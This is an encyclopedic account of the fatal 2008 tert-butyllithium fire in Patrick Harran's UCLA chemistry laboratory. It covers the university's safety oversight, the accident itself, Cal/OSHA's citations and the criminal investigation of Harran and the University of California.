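# The prosecution of Patrick Harran and the University of California after Sheri Sangji's death in a UCLA laboratory

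## Who answered for laboratory safety at UCLA before the fire

On 29 December 2008 a chemical fire in a laboratory at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), burned Sheharbano "Sheri" Sangji, a 23-year-old research assistant. She died of her injuries 18 days later. Los Angeles prosecutors later brought felony charges against her supervisor, the chemistry professor Patrick Harran, and against the Regents of the University of California. The Regents are the university's governing board and also its legal entity, so they were Sangji's employer. Both cases ended in agreements without a trial. The court dismissed the charges against Harran in 2018, and no court convicted him. Much of the dispute, then and since, has been about who was responsible for making chemists wear lab coats.

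In a university laboratory, most decisions rest with the principal investigator (PI), the professor or senior scientist who runs it, hires its staff and directs their work. Harran was the PI of the laboratory where Sangji worked. Universities also have a safety office whose staff inspect laboratories and advise on the rules. UCLA's is the Office of Environment, Health and Safety (EH&S). Cal/OSHA, California's workplace safety regulator, is above both and can cite and fine employers.

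Cal/OSHA enforces a rule that employers whose laboratories use hazardous chemicals must keep a written Chemical Hygiene Plan. The plan must include standard operating procedures (written steps for a particular hazardous task), criteria for choosing measures that reduce exposure, and arrangements for training and medical attention. It must also specify which work needs approval in advance and designate a chemical hygiene officer. UCLA's plan was its Laboratory Safety Manual.

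Most of the evidence on how this worked in practice comes from Baudendistel's *University of California Los Angeles, Investigation Report* (2009). Brian Baudendistel was a senior investigator in Cal/OSHA's Bureau of Investigations, which investigates worker deaths and can recommend criminal charges to a prosecutor. He interviewed the director of the safety office, its manager for laboratory safety, the inspector for the chemistry department, Harran and several of Harran's researchers, each time with a lawyer for UCLA present. Some of what they told him survives as transcript and some only as his summary, which he warns is not verbatim. Because he was also building a criminal case, the safety staff's transcribed admissions about their own office are better evidence than his descriptions of it.

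### The rules on paper

UCLA's general rules on safety were in a document called Policy 811. Baudendistel quotes a text with an effective date of 1 July 1998. (The current policy, which UCLA (2020) issued in November of that year, replaced a version dated 5 September 2007, so his wording may not have been the latest at the time of the fire.)

In that text, the chancellor was responsible for implementing the policy across the campus, and the vice chancellors for implementing and enforcing it in their own areas. Deans and department heads had to set up safety programs and support them from their annual budgets. PIs and supervisors were responsible for compliance in the operations they controlled. The safety office was to monitor compliance, and it also had an enforcement role on paper, through "designated inspection and enforcement activity" from a vice chancellor or a safety committee. But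 the passage names no penalty and no procedure for stopping work, whereas the 2020 policy expressly allows the head of the office to terminate activities that endanger life.

The Laboratory Safety Manual went into more detail, nearly all of it about the PI. PIs and supervisors had "primary responsibility" for what their staff did and for conditions in their laboratories. They had to decide what protective equipment people needed, such as lab coats, gloves and eye protection, teach them the hazards of each task, supervise their work for safety, audit the laboratory themselves and investigate accidents. They also had to adopt new practices that the safety office recommended. The safety office was responsible for "assisting" departments and PIs in identifying hazards, training people, investigating accidents and complying with the law.

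The manual contained no ready-made standard operating procedures for particular chemicals. A PI whose group used hazardous substances also had to write these, on a form with spaces for the hazards, the required protective equipment, the response to a spill and the step-by-step protocol.

The University of California's *Management of Health, Safety and the Environment* (2005) likewise gave supervisors particular responsibility for the people who reported to them. An undated University of California research policy manual also makes PIs responsible for carrying out, in their own facilities, the written injury prevention program that state law requires of each campus.

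There is a sensible case for giving the PI first responsibility for safety, because the PI knows the chemistry and sees the laboratory far more often than an inspector who comes once a year. James Gibson, who became director of the safety office in September 2007, later acknowledged his own staff's limits. In *A research university's rapid response to a fatal chemistry accident* (2014), Gibson, Schröder and Wayne write that safety staff had little or no understanding of the experiments going on in laboratories, that researchers often knew little about safety policy, and that the two groups mistrusted each other. They add that research groups tended to see themselves as separate entities and to do what worked for them.

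This arrangement depends on PIs knowing the rules, and UCLA did little to make sure that they did. Gibson and William Peck, the manager for laboratory safety, both told Baudendistel that UCLA did not require safety training for PIs. Peck also said that neither his office nor the chemistry department assessed whether an incoming PI knew enough to comply with state and federal law. *Learning From UCLA* (2009), Kemsley's account for the trade magazine Chemical & Engineering News, reported that the safety office gave new graduate students a general safety class of about two hours at the start of each quarter. The PI had to teach everything specific to the laboratory.

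Harran told Baudendistel that nobody at UCLA had talked to him about a PI's duties in training and safety, either when he accepted the post or before his researchers arrived. He had signed a form acknowledging receipt of a safety handbook and agreeing to comply with safe work practices, one of a batch of papers he had to sign before his appointment could begin. He did not remember ever seeing the handbook, though he could not rule out that UCLA had sent it.

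### An inspection, step by step

Gibson said the safety office had 55 staff, about 20 of them inspectors, and the campus had about 2,000 laboratories. He was not sure of the 2,000 because his staff were still trying to establish the total. Gibson and colleagues later wrote that it was unclear at the time of the accident how many laboratories, PIs or researchers UCLA had. A count for 2012 came to 712 active PIs and 3,621 laboratory rooms. The room count is not directly comparable with Gibson's 2,000, because a room and a laboratory are not quite the same thing.

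The office had twenty inspectors for 2,000 laboratories, or 100 each, but it also handled fire safety, environmental programs and injury prevention. By Gibson's account, only five inspectors worked under Peck, who ran the laboratory inspections. Peck spoke of about 15 employees without saying how many did inspections. The chemistry department, where Peck thought injuries were most likely, had its own chemical safety officer, Michael Wheatley. Wheatley estimated that the department had about 250 laboratories, each generally due for one inspection a year. That is about one inspection every working day, in addition to teaching the safety classes and dealing with hazardous waste.

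Wheatley usually told the PI about a week before a visit so that somebody from the laboratory could accompany him. His checklist included chemical storage, fire safety, fume hoods, paperwork and protective equipment. For the last of these, he noted only whether the people he happened to see were wearing it, and did not check whether the laboratory had enough coats for everyone. He had never reviewed a standard operating procedure before the fire, and no rule required anybody to show him one. Peck said that inspectors would check whether a laboratory had such procedures on file, but acknowledged that they would not know when a task called for one.

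After the visit, the inspector turned the checklist into a report and sent it to the PI, usually with a copy to the department chair. The PI customarily had 30 days to correct the hazards, but Gibson, Peck and Wheatley all told Baudendistel that they knew of no policy setting a deadline. Baudendistel asked Wheatley whether he foresaw any problem with a practice that could let a violation continue for a month, and Wheatley said no.

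Gibson said that follow-up visits were largely at the inspector's discretion. If an inspector went back and found the hazard still there, he issued another report. Peck could not recall whether his office had ever issued more than two reports on the same problem. He described the repeat report as the only mechanism the office had, apart from an understanding that his staff could take a serious matter to the director. He remembered discussing uncorrected problems with James Greenwood, an earlier director, but not the outcome, and nobody had documented the discussions.

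Gibson and Peck, both under oath, disagreed about whether the office could do anything stronger. Gibson said that an inspector had authority to shut a laboratory down but would need to see "something serious" first. He could not recall a shutdown, or a PI who had refused to correct a problem. Baudendistel asked Peck whether the office had any enforcement authority to get problems corrected. Peck said no, and agreed that inspection findings were basically recommendations.

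The two accounts can be partly reconciled. Gibson may have meant an emergency power for immediate danger, and Peck may have meant routine findings, for which an inspector could only write another report. But Peck is the better witness to what the office actually did. He had worked there for about 15 years and had managed laboratory safety since 2002, while Gibson had been director for little more than a year when the fire broke out. Gibson also could not remember anyone using the power to close laboratories, so it would have given a professor little reason to worry about a report on missing lab coats. The office therefore had very little leverage to make a scientist comply.

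Inspectors also missed hazards before the fire. In the month after it, a team of specialists inspected more than 300 laboratories, storerooms and shops in the chemistry department. In eleven laboratories they found cabinets for water-reactive chemicals directly under emergency showers. According to Gibson and colleagues, this fault had gone unnoticed and uncorrected for over a decade. On the schedule that Gibson and Peck described, those laboratories should have had about ten annual inspections in that time.

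### What the safety office knew about lab coats

By contrast, nobody in the office was surprised by the absence of lab coats. In 2000 Peck went through its inspection reports and found that the most common violations were missing laboratory manuals, badly stored acids and bases, lack of protective equipment and lack of documentation. He put the results in a newsletter to everyone in the chemistry department. In about 2004 he pulled the same data from newer reports and, he told Baudendistel, found the same problems. This time he did not write up the findings but passed them to his inspectors so that they would check those points. The office did not inspect more often, and Peck could not recall issuing any directive beyond the newsletter.

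He said the usual problem with protective equipment was that people wore neither safety glasses nor lab coats. He attributed this to culture. Professors were hard to convince, he said, and "if the professors didn't enforce it, nobody did." His staff reminded them repeatedly. He called the problem common knowledge and believed he had raised it with Gibson, though he could not recall a particular conversation. Wheatley, who said he was in a laboratory at least once a day, estimated that about a fifth of the people he saw there were not wearing lab coats.

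Gibson's answers about laboratory safety are hard to reconcile. He said he had known before Sangji's accident that researchers were going without protective equipment, but then said the matter had not really been on his radar and he could recall no discussion of it. He said he knew of no systematic problem in chemistry, although Peck had twice counted violations in that department. Asked who was responsible for correcting such problems, he agreed that Peck was, then added the inspector, himself and everybody up to the chancellor.

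Safety staff were unsure whether lab coats were compulsory. Peck called the manual's wording on protective equipment both a requirement and a recommendation. Wheatley agreed that UCLA had no policy requiring the equipment, saying "It's all recommendation." He also said that nothing happened to a PI who failed to enforce its use. This matters for any judgment on the professors, because a PI who asked the safety office whether coats were mandatory could have received either answer.

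Two people in the department had already been burned while not wearing lab coats. On 13 November 2007 Matthew Graf, a graduate student in microbiology, was sterilizing a glass rod by dipping it in ethanol and passing it through a burner flame. He knocked over the ethanol, which splashed onto his hands and chest and caught fire. He was wearing a polyester shirt over a cotton one, and the polyester melted onto the cotton. The flames had gone out by the time he reached the emergency shower in the hallway. He walked to the emergency room and the next day entered a burn center, where he spent about a week and had surgery on his hands. Graf told Baudendistel that researchers could decide for themselves whether to wear a coat. When Baudendistel arrived to interview him in September 2009, eight months after Sangji's death, Graf was at a laboratory bench without one.

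The safety office investigated the accident. Peck discussed it with the colleague who handled it but did not read the report at the time, and Gibson learned of the accident only after the fire that killed Sangji. Baudendistel asked Peck whether the office had done anything extra to correct the problem or warn people, and it had not. Peck saw it as a familiar kind of accident, in which alcohol was too close to a flame, and he recalled that the PI had dismissed it as very minor.

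Jonah Chung, a graduate student working one floor below Harran's temporary laboratories, was hurt in an explosion on 22 December 2008. A reaction he was distilling gave off white smoke, and then the vessel exploded, throwing glass, hot oil and chemicals at him. He had burns on his face, arms and torso and deep cuts on his forehead and neck. He was wearing ordinary prescription glasses, with no lab coat, gloves or goggles. *New details emerge in fatal UCLA lab fire* (Los Angeles Times, April 2009) quotes an accident report that evidently concerns the same explosion, though the article does not name the student. The student had told a university investigator that he had received safety training at his previous university but none at UCLA since transferring there in 2007.

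Baudendistel calls both accidents "unreported", presumably meaning that UCLA had not told Cal/OSHA, since the safety office had a report on each. He treats both as warnings that the university ignored. That seems fair for Graf's accident, which left the office thirteen months to act. It is less fair for Chung's explosion, which happened only a week before the fire in Harran's laboratory, with the winter holiday in between. Even a much better safety office might have changed nothing in that time.

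### The inspection of Harran's laboratories

Harran joined UCLA on 1 July 2008 from the University of Texas Southwestern Medical Center, with a start-up fund of $3.2 million. His permanent laboratories on the fifth floor of the Molecular Sciences Building were still under renovation, so the group moved into temporary rooms on the fourth. These had no stockroom and, by his estimate, 30 to 40 percent of the space. He had brought 2,000 to 3,000 chemicals with him. The safety office added new laboratories to its yearly inspection cycle rather than inspecting them before research began, and Harran's group had been working for about three months when it was inspected.

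The inspector, Wheatley, was almost as new to UCLA as the laboratory. He had joined in May 2008 and made his first inspections there that October, including Harran's laboratories. He had previously inspected laboratories at a medical center, but mainly for biological hazards. For the UCLA job, Peck gave him some instruction, and he had the checklist to work from.

Wheatley inspected the laboratory on 30 October, accompanied by Andrew Roberts, a graduate student of Harran's. The problems he found included more than 10 gallons of flammable solvents stored outside the proper cabinets and gas cylinders without proper restraints. Kemsley notes that some of these storage problems may have come from habits formed under Texas rules, since California requires two straps on a gas cylinder and Texas only one. Wheatley also wrote that people in rooms 4211 and 4221 were not wearing eye protection, gloves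 or lab coats, and that coats and gloves "must be worn" by anyone doing research or handling hazardous materials there. Sangji caught fire in room 4221 two months later. Her time card shows her at work on the day of the inspection, but nobody has placed her in the room while Wheatley was there.

The written finding is clear, but what Wheatley said aloud is disputed. In his first interview with Baudendistel, he said that he had seen two people without coats, apparently not doing any work, and had told Roberts that everyone in the laboratory had to wear one. Roberts said under oath that Wheatley had told him wearing a coat was at the researcher's discretion. In a second interview, Wheatley could not remember whether he had said that, and he accepted that telling people they had to wear coats would not have matched university policy at the time. He also now said that three people in the laboratory,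 including Roberts, had been without coats.

Harran gave the same account as Roberts, who had told it to him. He told Baudendistel that his group could not work out whom Wheatley had seen, that he had suspected the finding referred to people in the student offices, and that Roberts did not understand why an inspector would fault them for breaking a rule that the same inspector had just told them did not exist. Harran did not contact Wheatley to clear it up. He also said that he encouraged people to wear coats and reminded them when they did not. Roberts recalled that he himself went without a coat almost every day, and that Harran saw this and said nothing.

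Harran said he would not call wearing lab coats a requirement in his earlier Texas laboratory, because that would imply some way of rigorously enforcing it, and some people made their own decisions when he was not there. Peck had described his office's position toward professors in much the same way. The safety office left enforcement to the principal investigator. Harran, by his own account, encouraged his staff to wear coats and saw the lack of a firm university rule as a reason to doubt the inspector's finding.

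Wheatley believed that he had asked for the laboratory's safety documentation, and he confirmed that it had none, although other UCLA laboratories routinely did. He would ordinarily have put this in his report, but he left it out because the group was new and because he was revising the Laboratory Safety Manual and had no copy to give them. The revision consisted of new addresses and contact details. He later gave Harran a manual, but could not say when. He kept no log of such handovers, although Gibson believed that the inspectors did. Harran thought that he had received his copy after the inspection, but could not say whether it was before or after the fire.

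According to correspondence reported by Kemsley, Wheatley e-mailed Harran on 5 November to ask for a time to go over the report, and noted that the laboratory had corrected some deficiencies on the spot. By custom, the 30 days started then and would have ended about 5 December. On 12 November Harran asked whether the meeting could wait until his group had moved upstairs. "Our labs on four are overcrowded and disorganized," he wrote, adding that he had not planned to be in temporary space for so long and expected to move soon. Wheatley replied that the delay should be no problem.

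It is unclear what the two men had agreed. The words Kemsley quotes are about a meeting, but Baudendistel's summary of his interview with Wheatley describes the same exchange as a request, which Wheatley granted, for more time to comply with the findings. In either case, they set no new date. Wheatley was only vaguely aware that the move was due some time in December, and he described no plan to look at the fourth-floor rooms again before then.

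Harran defended himself in e-mails to colleagues in early 2009, which the Los Angeles Times obtained through a public records request. He complained that a UCLA investigator's report made it sound as though he had deliberately flouted policy. He wrote that he had made as many of the corrections as he could in a laboratory that was about to move and that the safety office was to reinspect afterwards. He also wrote of the "pitiful state of the safety office". Roberts told Baudendistel that he and a postdoctoral researcher had corrected most of the items in the report.

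This defense is reasonable for the solvents, at least in part, because a cramped floor without a stockroom has few places to put them. After the fire, Cal/OSHA's investigators noted from photographs that about 14 gallons of flammable liquids had been inside one hood. The defense doesn't apply to the lab coats, which the department's stockroom sold and the group could have worn in its existing laboratory. Wheatley could have granted more time for storage and still insisted on coats that same week. But the office's practice was to give a PI one deadline for the whole report, and when Harran asked to wait, Wheatley postponed all of it. The group moved upstairs in early January 2009, a few days after the fire.

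## The fire of 29 December 2008

Sheri Sangji grew up in Karachi and followed her older sister, Naveen, to Pomona College in California, where she earned a chemistry degree in May 2008. She had decided to go to law school and worked as a chemist while she applied, according to the Toronto Star article *A young lab worker, a professor and a deadly accident* (Allen, 2014).

Sangji's first job was at Norac Pharma, a company east of Los Angeles, where she spent a few months on a single project. Her supervisor wrote that she first watched each new experiment, then repeated it with him present, and never worked in the laboratory without more experienced chemists around. She then answered Harran's advertisement for a research associate. He interviewed her for up to an hour, thought she had more laboratory experience than most people her age, and hired her from 13 October 2008. By his estimate, she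 spent two-thirds of her time helping to set up new analytical instruments and the rest on organic chemistry.

Harran had arrived in July. He had a doctorate from Yale and had joined the Texas medical center in 1997, where he made versions of natural molecules that might work as drugs. At the time of the fire he supervised about seven paid researchers and expected to have more than 20. His office was one floor above the temporary laboratories, and he generally visited them three or four times a day when he was on campus.

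### The chemical and the reaction

The chemical that burned Sangji was tert-butyllithium, which is pyrophoric, meaning it catches fire on contact with air. The carbon atom bonded to its lithium is so rich in electrons that it reacts at once with oxygen or moisture, giving off enough heat to start a fire. Contact with water also produces flammable gas. Manufacturers sell tert-butyllithium dissolved in a solvent, in this case pentane, which is extremely flammable and fuels the fire if the solution spills.

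Chemists keep the liquid under nitrogen and move it between sealed containers with either a syringe or a cannula, a tube with a needle at each end that connects the containers directly. The cannula is safer for large quantities.

Sangji needed tert-butyllithium for the first step of a longer synthesis. She had run the reaction on 17 October with about 54 ml of it, and on 29 December she planned to make three times as much product, which required 159.5 ml. E. J. Corey, a Nobel laureate at Harvard, told Kemsley that the reaction was an acceptable way to make the compound. Later arguments have been about how she handled the tert-butyllithium.

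### The afternoon of the fire

UCLA was on its winter break, and only three of Harran's researchers were working: Sangji and two postdoctoral researchers, Weifeng Chen and Hui Ding. Harran spoke to Sangji that morning. He knew she was going to repeat the reaction on a larger scale, but said he did not know how much larger. He later called the scale appropriate.

According to Discover's *Death in the Lab*, Harran outlined the procedure to Sangji, but prosecutors said that his only direction was to "be careful". Harran told Baudendistel that he had never discussed the protocol in Sangji's October notes with her, which makes a detailed briefing that morning unlikely.

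In the afternoon, Sangji was working unsupervised at her fume hood in room 4221. The hood was crowded with equipment, so she had to work near its front edge. She was drawing about 53 ml of the tert-butyllithium at a time into a 60 ml plastic syringe when the plunger came out of the barrel. The liquid spilled onto her hands and torso and caught fire. She was wearing nitrile gloves and a synthetic sweatshirt, but no lab coat. It is unclear whether she was wearing eye protection.

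At the hospital she told investigators from the city fire department that she had pulled the plunger out too far and that hexane, a flammable solvent, had spilled on her clothes and ignited. Kemsley accepts that she knocked over an open flask of hexane. Baudendistel objects that the reaction did not use hexane and that there was no open container of it in or around her hood. Allen writes that the spilled solvent was pentane. Pentane is the simplest explanation, because it was already in the reagent and the investigator who took her statement also got the reagent's name wrong. But she described the solvent as a second chemical, and nobody has settled the point.

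Sangji ran toward the exit, away from the emergency shower in the room. Chen wrapped his lab coat around her, but the coat caught fire and he had to drop it. He then poured water over her from a nearby sink while she sat on the floor. Ding heard her scream from the adjacent laboratory, came in, and saw a burning bottle lying on its side in the hood. He called 911 and then fetched Harran, who found her badly burned and asking for more water. Harran went down to the road to direct the emergency crews.

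The university's police dispatcher logged the call at 2:54 p.m., and the first crews reached the building at 3:01. Medical staff put Sangji on a rolling chair and moved her under the shower, so at least seven minutes had passed since the call before she got there. (Baudendistel gives the time of the accident as about 1 p.m. in one place and 3 p.m. in another, and Ding remembered 2 p.m. The dispatch log is the best evidence.)

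Sangji had second- and third-degree burns over about 43 percent of her body. She was conscious at first and worried that she would lose the use of her hands. Her doctors expected her to live, Allen writes, but then her organs began to fail, and her heart stopped during a third operation to remove dead tissue. The doctors declared her brain-dead, and her family took her off life support on 16 January 2009. On the day of her funeral in Los Angeles, a letter arrived at her apartment offering her a place at Berkeley's law school.

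### How her method differed from the supplier's advice

Sigma-Aldrich, which made the tert-butyllithium, published two technical bulletins on handling it. AL-164, on pyrophoric chemicals, asks that all users be "fully qualified and experienced laboratory workers" and first read AL-134, which describes the syringe and cannula methods. After the fire, Harran gave the safety office AL-134 as his laboratory's standard operating procedure. He later told Baudendistel that the group followed it "in a general way" and that chemists in his field passed such knowledge from one generation to the next.

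Sangji's needle was much too short. Sigma-Aldrich recommends a needle 1 to 2 feet long, which can reach the liquid in an upright, clamped bottle. Hers was about 2 inches long (Kemsley gives 1.5 inches, and Baudendistel gives both 2 and 2½). Any of these lengths meant she had to tip the bottle or lay it on its side, so she could not clamp it and had to steady it with one hand while working a large syringe with the other.

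Harran worked out much the same scenario. He said Sangji should have used a needle of 6 or 8 inches and that she had not worked this way when he was with her. But when he demonstrated a transfer to university officials the day after the fire, he used a needle that Joel Aplin, a UCLA deputy fire marshal, remembered as about 1½ to 2 inches long. Two of the safety staff who met Harran that day recalled him calling Sangji's method appropriate.

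The 60 ml syringe was too small for the 53 ml Sangji was drawing. At that volume, little of the plunger is still inside the barrel. Mark Potyen, a Sigma-Aldrich scientist, said the usual rule for pyrophoric liquids is to use a syringe with twice the volume of the liquid, which here means at least 106 ml. Plastic syringes came no larger than 60 ml. Sangji's had a raised ring inside the barrel to keep the plunger from coming out, but the manufacturer's American representative said the ring could resist at most 10 pounds of pressure.

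AL-134 is less clear about the maximum volume. One passage limits a syringe to 50 ml and another to 100 ml, so her 53 ml portions were slightly over one limit and well under the other. Chemists in Harran's group also had different habits. Ding knew the rule that a syringe should hold twice the volume being drawn. Paul Hurley, the senior postdoctoral researcher until he left in November 2008, said that he would draw 10 ml into a 10 ml syringe. Harran normally drew about 40 ml into a 60 ml syringe, which also breaks the rule, and he conceded that 50 ml was "pushing it".

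In AL-134, Sigma-Aldrich also advises chemists to let nitrogen pressure push the plunger back instead of pulling it by hand. Pulling can let in air, which reacts with the liquid and leaves solids that make the plunger stick. Reusing a syringe carries a similar risk. Harran himself pulled plungers by hand because he thought a pressurized bottle "a little dangerous", and Ding also worried about too much pressure. Sangji was therefore following the laboratory's custom when she pulled the plunger. Baudendistel thinks she was also using one syringe for several transfers, which was also common there.

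Nobody can say exactly why the plunger came out. The syringe melted, and fire officials had asked Harran to shut down the reaction before anyone photographed the hood. Kemsley lists several possible causes, including a plunger stuck by moisture or earlier use, a closed nitrogen line that left Sangji pulling against a partial vacuum, and Sangji simply pulling the plunger too far. Her statement best fits the last of these, but she could also have pulled too far while tugging at a stuck plunger. The syringe was so full that she had little room for error in either case.

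The Los Angeles Times' *UCLA lab fire probe criticized* reported in June 2009 that Cal/OSHA's first investigator put the volume at 20 ml, although Naveen Sangji said she had told him of three transfers of 50 ml each. The family also complained that he had ignored signs of tampering. On the evening of the fire, Harran had Ding and Chen remove drums of solvent from the room. He told fire marshals that the drums had nothing to do with the accident but "it just looked bad". University police concluded that no crime had taken place. Baudendistel compared photographs from the two days and found no sign that anyone had altered Sangji's hood.

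### Whether anyone had trained her

Harran told the fire marshals in February 2009 that Sangji had trained with a postdoctoral researcher and that he thought she had done the procedure three times before. He also believed that she had used such reagents in college. Her UCLA notebook covers 16 reactions but shows that she had done the procedure only once before the day of the fire, on 17 October. UCLA told Kemsley that it had no evidence of any other run. Her college adviser and the president of Norac both said that she had not worked with pyrophoric chemicals under them. Baudendistel calls Harran's claims "at best misleading", though Harran had hedged them and may have been mistaken.

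Harran watched Sangji work once in her first days, when she transferred an air-sensitive but non-pyrophoric chemical without difficulty. According to the Center for Public Integrity's *Tragic lab accident kills young worker* (2012), he also watched her first run with tert-butyllithium a few days later, but he told Baudendistel that he had not known about the run on the day it took place.

He argued that the technique was essentially the same for both chemicals. He was right about the movements, but a slip has very different consequences. Potyen said there was very little to worry about in filling a syringe to capacity with a liquid that isn't pyrophoric. Hurley had himself popped the plunger out of a syringe a handful of times and spilled some reagent, "but nothing of any consequence". He thought that most likely none of these spills had involved a pyrophoric chemical, because he would have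 remembered a fire.

Hurley was supposed to have taught Sangji how to transfer tert-butyllithium. Harran said he had told her to work with somebody who had done a procedure before, and he assumed that Hurley would show her how to do the transfer. Harran never asked what Hurley had told her, and he never discussed the chemical or AL-134 with her himself. Hurley remembered only a general request from Harran to help junior people when they had trouble.

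On 16 October Sangji e-mailed Hurley to ask for his protocol. He believed he had walked next door, given her a printed procedure and probably helped her, but he could not recall doing so or discussing the hazards. Two colleagues supported his belief that he had helped. Roberts said Hurley had instructed her on the reaction, and Ding saw them setting it up at her hood.

Ding also noticed a cannula (a double-ended needle) there and assumed she would use it for the tert-butyllithium. If he was right, she had learned the safer method in October and later abandoned it. But her notes for that day record that she used a double-ended needle for a different liquid, later in the same reaction. Ding did not see her transfer the tert-butyllithium, so the cannula he saw may have been for that later step.

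Hurley said he filled syringes to capacity, usually left the bottle unclamped, pulled the plunger by hand, pulled harder if it stuck, and used the same syringe again. He may never have read AL-134. Baudendistel saw many of the same faults in Sangji's work on 29 December and inferred that Hurley had given her some guidance. This seems right, and it weakens Baudendistel's other suggestion that she may have had no training at all. She had probably learned the method from Hurley, a skilled chemist with bad habits, and then used it once, successfully. If she drew the October quantity into a 60 ml syringe in one go, she had already overfilled it without being hurt.

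Neal Langerman, a chemical safety consultant who testified for the prosecution, said that Sangji should not have handled tert-butyllithium without specific training and study of the manufacturer's instructions, according to the Associated Press' *Expert witness*. Her junior position alone did not disqualify her from the work. Potyen said that many of Sigma-Aldrich's own operators have only a bachelor's degree, but that the company shows them the procedure and supervises them until they are proficient. Nobody in Harran's laboratory checked that Sangji was proficient.

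UCLA had not given Sangji its general safety class either. Harran said his assistant had heard that the class was not offered for Sangji's type of job. Gibson told Kemsley that Sangji would have been expected to attend in January.

### Lab coats

*UCLA chemistry professor ordered to stand trial in fatal lab fire* (Los Angeles Times, 2013) reports that Harran and UCLA maintained from the outset that Sangji was an experienced chemist who chose not to wear a lab coat. Baudendistel found no evidence that anyone had issued her one. Purchase records for Harran's account list three coats, all ordered before she started and apparently for other people. Harran was fairly certain he had asked her to order one, and said there were spares in the laboratory. His lawyers pointed out that Norac had issued her five, but Norac leased its coats and had no reason to think she had taken any with her.

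Ding said under oath that Sangji had a coat and that he had occasionally seen her wearing it, which helps Harran. Chen had also found an unused coat in a laboratory drawer and started wearing it. Sangji could therefore probably have put on a coat that afternoon, even though no record exists of UCLA giving her one.

Three of Sangji's colleagues, Roberts, Chen and Hurley, said that she often did not wear a lab coat, and a fourth, Ding, had seen her working at her hood without one. Harran said that she was wearing one every time he could remember seeing her in the laboratory.

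It is unclear how much a coat would have helped Sangji, and Harran's lawyers were right that nobody could guarantee a different outcome. Harran thought cotton was sufficient protection against tert-butyllithium. Potyen called a fire-resistant coat "the bare minimum", and Harran acknowledged that his laboratory had none. Chen's coat burned when he wrapped it around her, but by then her clothes were already alight. Even a cotton coat worn from the start might have kept some of the liquid off her synthetic sweatshirt, and she might have been able to throw the coat off, but it would not have protected her hands.

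Harran knew that some of his staff did not wear lab coats. He told Baudendistel that Hurley often went without one and Roberts sometimes did, and the October inspection had documented the problem. Yet according to Gibson, Harran was surprised the day after the fire that people in his laboratory were not wearing protective equipment, because he had asked them to. Harran maintained that the staff he saw without coats had not been doing anything dangerous at the time, and that he had never seen Sangji at her fume hood without one. In Baudendistel's interviews, no colleague describes Harran watching her handle tert-butyllithium.

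## From a fine to felony charges, 2009 to 2011

On 4 May 2009 Cal/OSHA fined UCLA $31,875 over Sangji's accident. It issued four citations, all to the university as her employer. None named Harran, and Cal/OSHA did not classify any of the violations as willful.

### The four citations

Two of the citations came under section 3203 of Title 8 of the California Code of Regulations, which requires every employer to run a written Injury and Illness Prevention Program. Employers must record each employee's safety training, including the dates, type of training and trainer, and keep the record for at least a year. Cal/OSHA found no records of chemical safety training for the people who worked in room 4221. The section also requires procedures for correcting unsafe conditions within a time that suits the severity of the hazard. On this point, Cal/OSHA relied on Wheatley's October findings about lab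 coats and solvents.

Section 5191, the rule that requires a Chemical Hygiene Plan, also requires employers to teach laboratory staff how to detect a release of a hazardous chemical, what harm the chemicals can do and how to protect themselves. Cal/OSHA found that the employees it interviewed had not had this training, according to Baudendistel, who reproduces the citations. The remaining citation was for section 3383, which reads, "Clothing appropriate for the work being done shall be worn." Cal/OSHA found that Sangji's synthetic sweatshirt did not meet that standard.

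Cal/OSHA classed the missing records as a "regulatory" violation and the other three violations as serious. It called only the clothing violation "accident-related". According to the Los Angeles Times' *State fines UCLA in fatal lab fire*, the missing lab coat accounted for $18,000 of the fine, leaving $13,875 for the rest. The base penalty for a serious violation was $18,000 and the maximum was $25,000.

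These sums were small compared with Harran's $3.2 million start-up fund, but the fine was the largest in seven recent cases from academic laboratories and the chemical and biotechnology industries. The other six cases, none of which involved a death, brought fines of $1,200 to $19,135. Dean Fryer, a Cal/OSHA spokesman, said the penalties were not designed to compensate for a loss of life.

UCLA did not appeal. Harran said in a statement that the inspection and training records had little relation to the accident and that Sangji was an experienced chemist. But he added: "I underestimated her understanding of the care necessary when working with such materials." Sangji's sister Naveen complained that Cal/OSHA's ten pages did not explain what had happened.

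Cal/OSHA inspected UCLA again in August 2009 and February 2010. The Center for Public Integrity counts 16 more violations from those visits, five of them serious and one a repeat of a serious violation, and reports that UCLA paid $36,690. The student newspaper, the Daily Bruin (2012), reports a fine of about $68,000 in February 2010, after Cal/OSHA found that UCLA had not implemented policies on protective clothing and training. The larger figure may be what Cal/OSHA first demanded and the smaller what UCLA finally paid, but neither outlet explains the difference. Cal/OSHA also cited UCLA for failing to report Matthew Graf's burns in 2007, a citation the university was still contesting in 2012.

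### The criminal inquiry

Fryer said that after any fatal accident, Cal/OSHA prepares a further report for the district attorney, who decides whether to prosecute. Baudendistel calls his inquiry mandatory because the death involved a violation of safety laws. According to the Center for Public Integrity, Cal/OSHA sent prosecutors 486 cases from 2001 through 2011, mostly deaths, and 174 of them led to criminal charges.

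Because Sangji lived for 18 days, the Bureau of Investigations learned of the case late and never examined the scene. UCLA's fire investigator, Joel Aplin, had not kept the syringe as evidence because he considered the laboratory an accident scene, not a crime scene.

In other ways Baudendistel had much more evidence than his colleagues. The Cal/OSHA engineer behind the May citations had interviewed Harran, Ding and Chen on a single day in January 2009. Between June and November Baudendistel questioned at least fourteen people, many of them under oath, and reviewed more than 1,300 pages that UCLA had produced under subpoena. He questioned Hurley in Edmonton, where the chemist had taken a job.

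He finished his 95-page report on 23 December 2009. Its first page lists involuntary manslaughter, under section 192 of the Penal Code, and a willful safety violation resulting in death, under section 6425(a) of the Labor Code. He named Harran and the university as suspects. The public did not see the report until January 2012, when the Los Angeles Times obtained it.

Baudendistel concluded that UCLA's safety practices were so defective that its Chemical Hygiene Plan and injury prevention program were "essentially non-existent". He blamed the university for letting professors break safety rules without consequence, for doing nothing effective after two people had been burned while not wearing lab coats, and for never checking whether a new principal investigator could comply with the law.

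Baudendistel concluded that Harran had not properly trained Sangji, had not used a real standard operating procedure, and had neither provided suitable clothing nor made sure that people wore it. He wrote that Harran "simply disregarded the open and obvious dangers" and knowingly exposed Sangji to a foreseeable risk of serious injury or death. If Harran had done these things properly, he wrote, her death "would have been prevented".

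Harran's lawyer, Thomas O'Brien, said the report contained "numerous misstatements," but the Los Angeles Times article that quotes him, *Report faults professor, UCLA in death of lab assistant*, gives no examples. LAist reported that the defense later attacked Baudendistel's credibility too.

The report is much better as a collection of evidence than as a legal argument. Its conclusion never discusses what "willfully" means, although the felony depends on that word. Baudendistel also writes in the conclusion that "no evidence exists" that anyone had issued Sangji a lab coat, without mentioning Ding's testimony that she had one. The evidence about lab coats doesn't support his certainty that the death was preventable.

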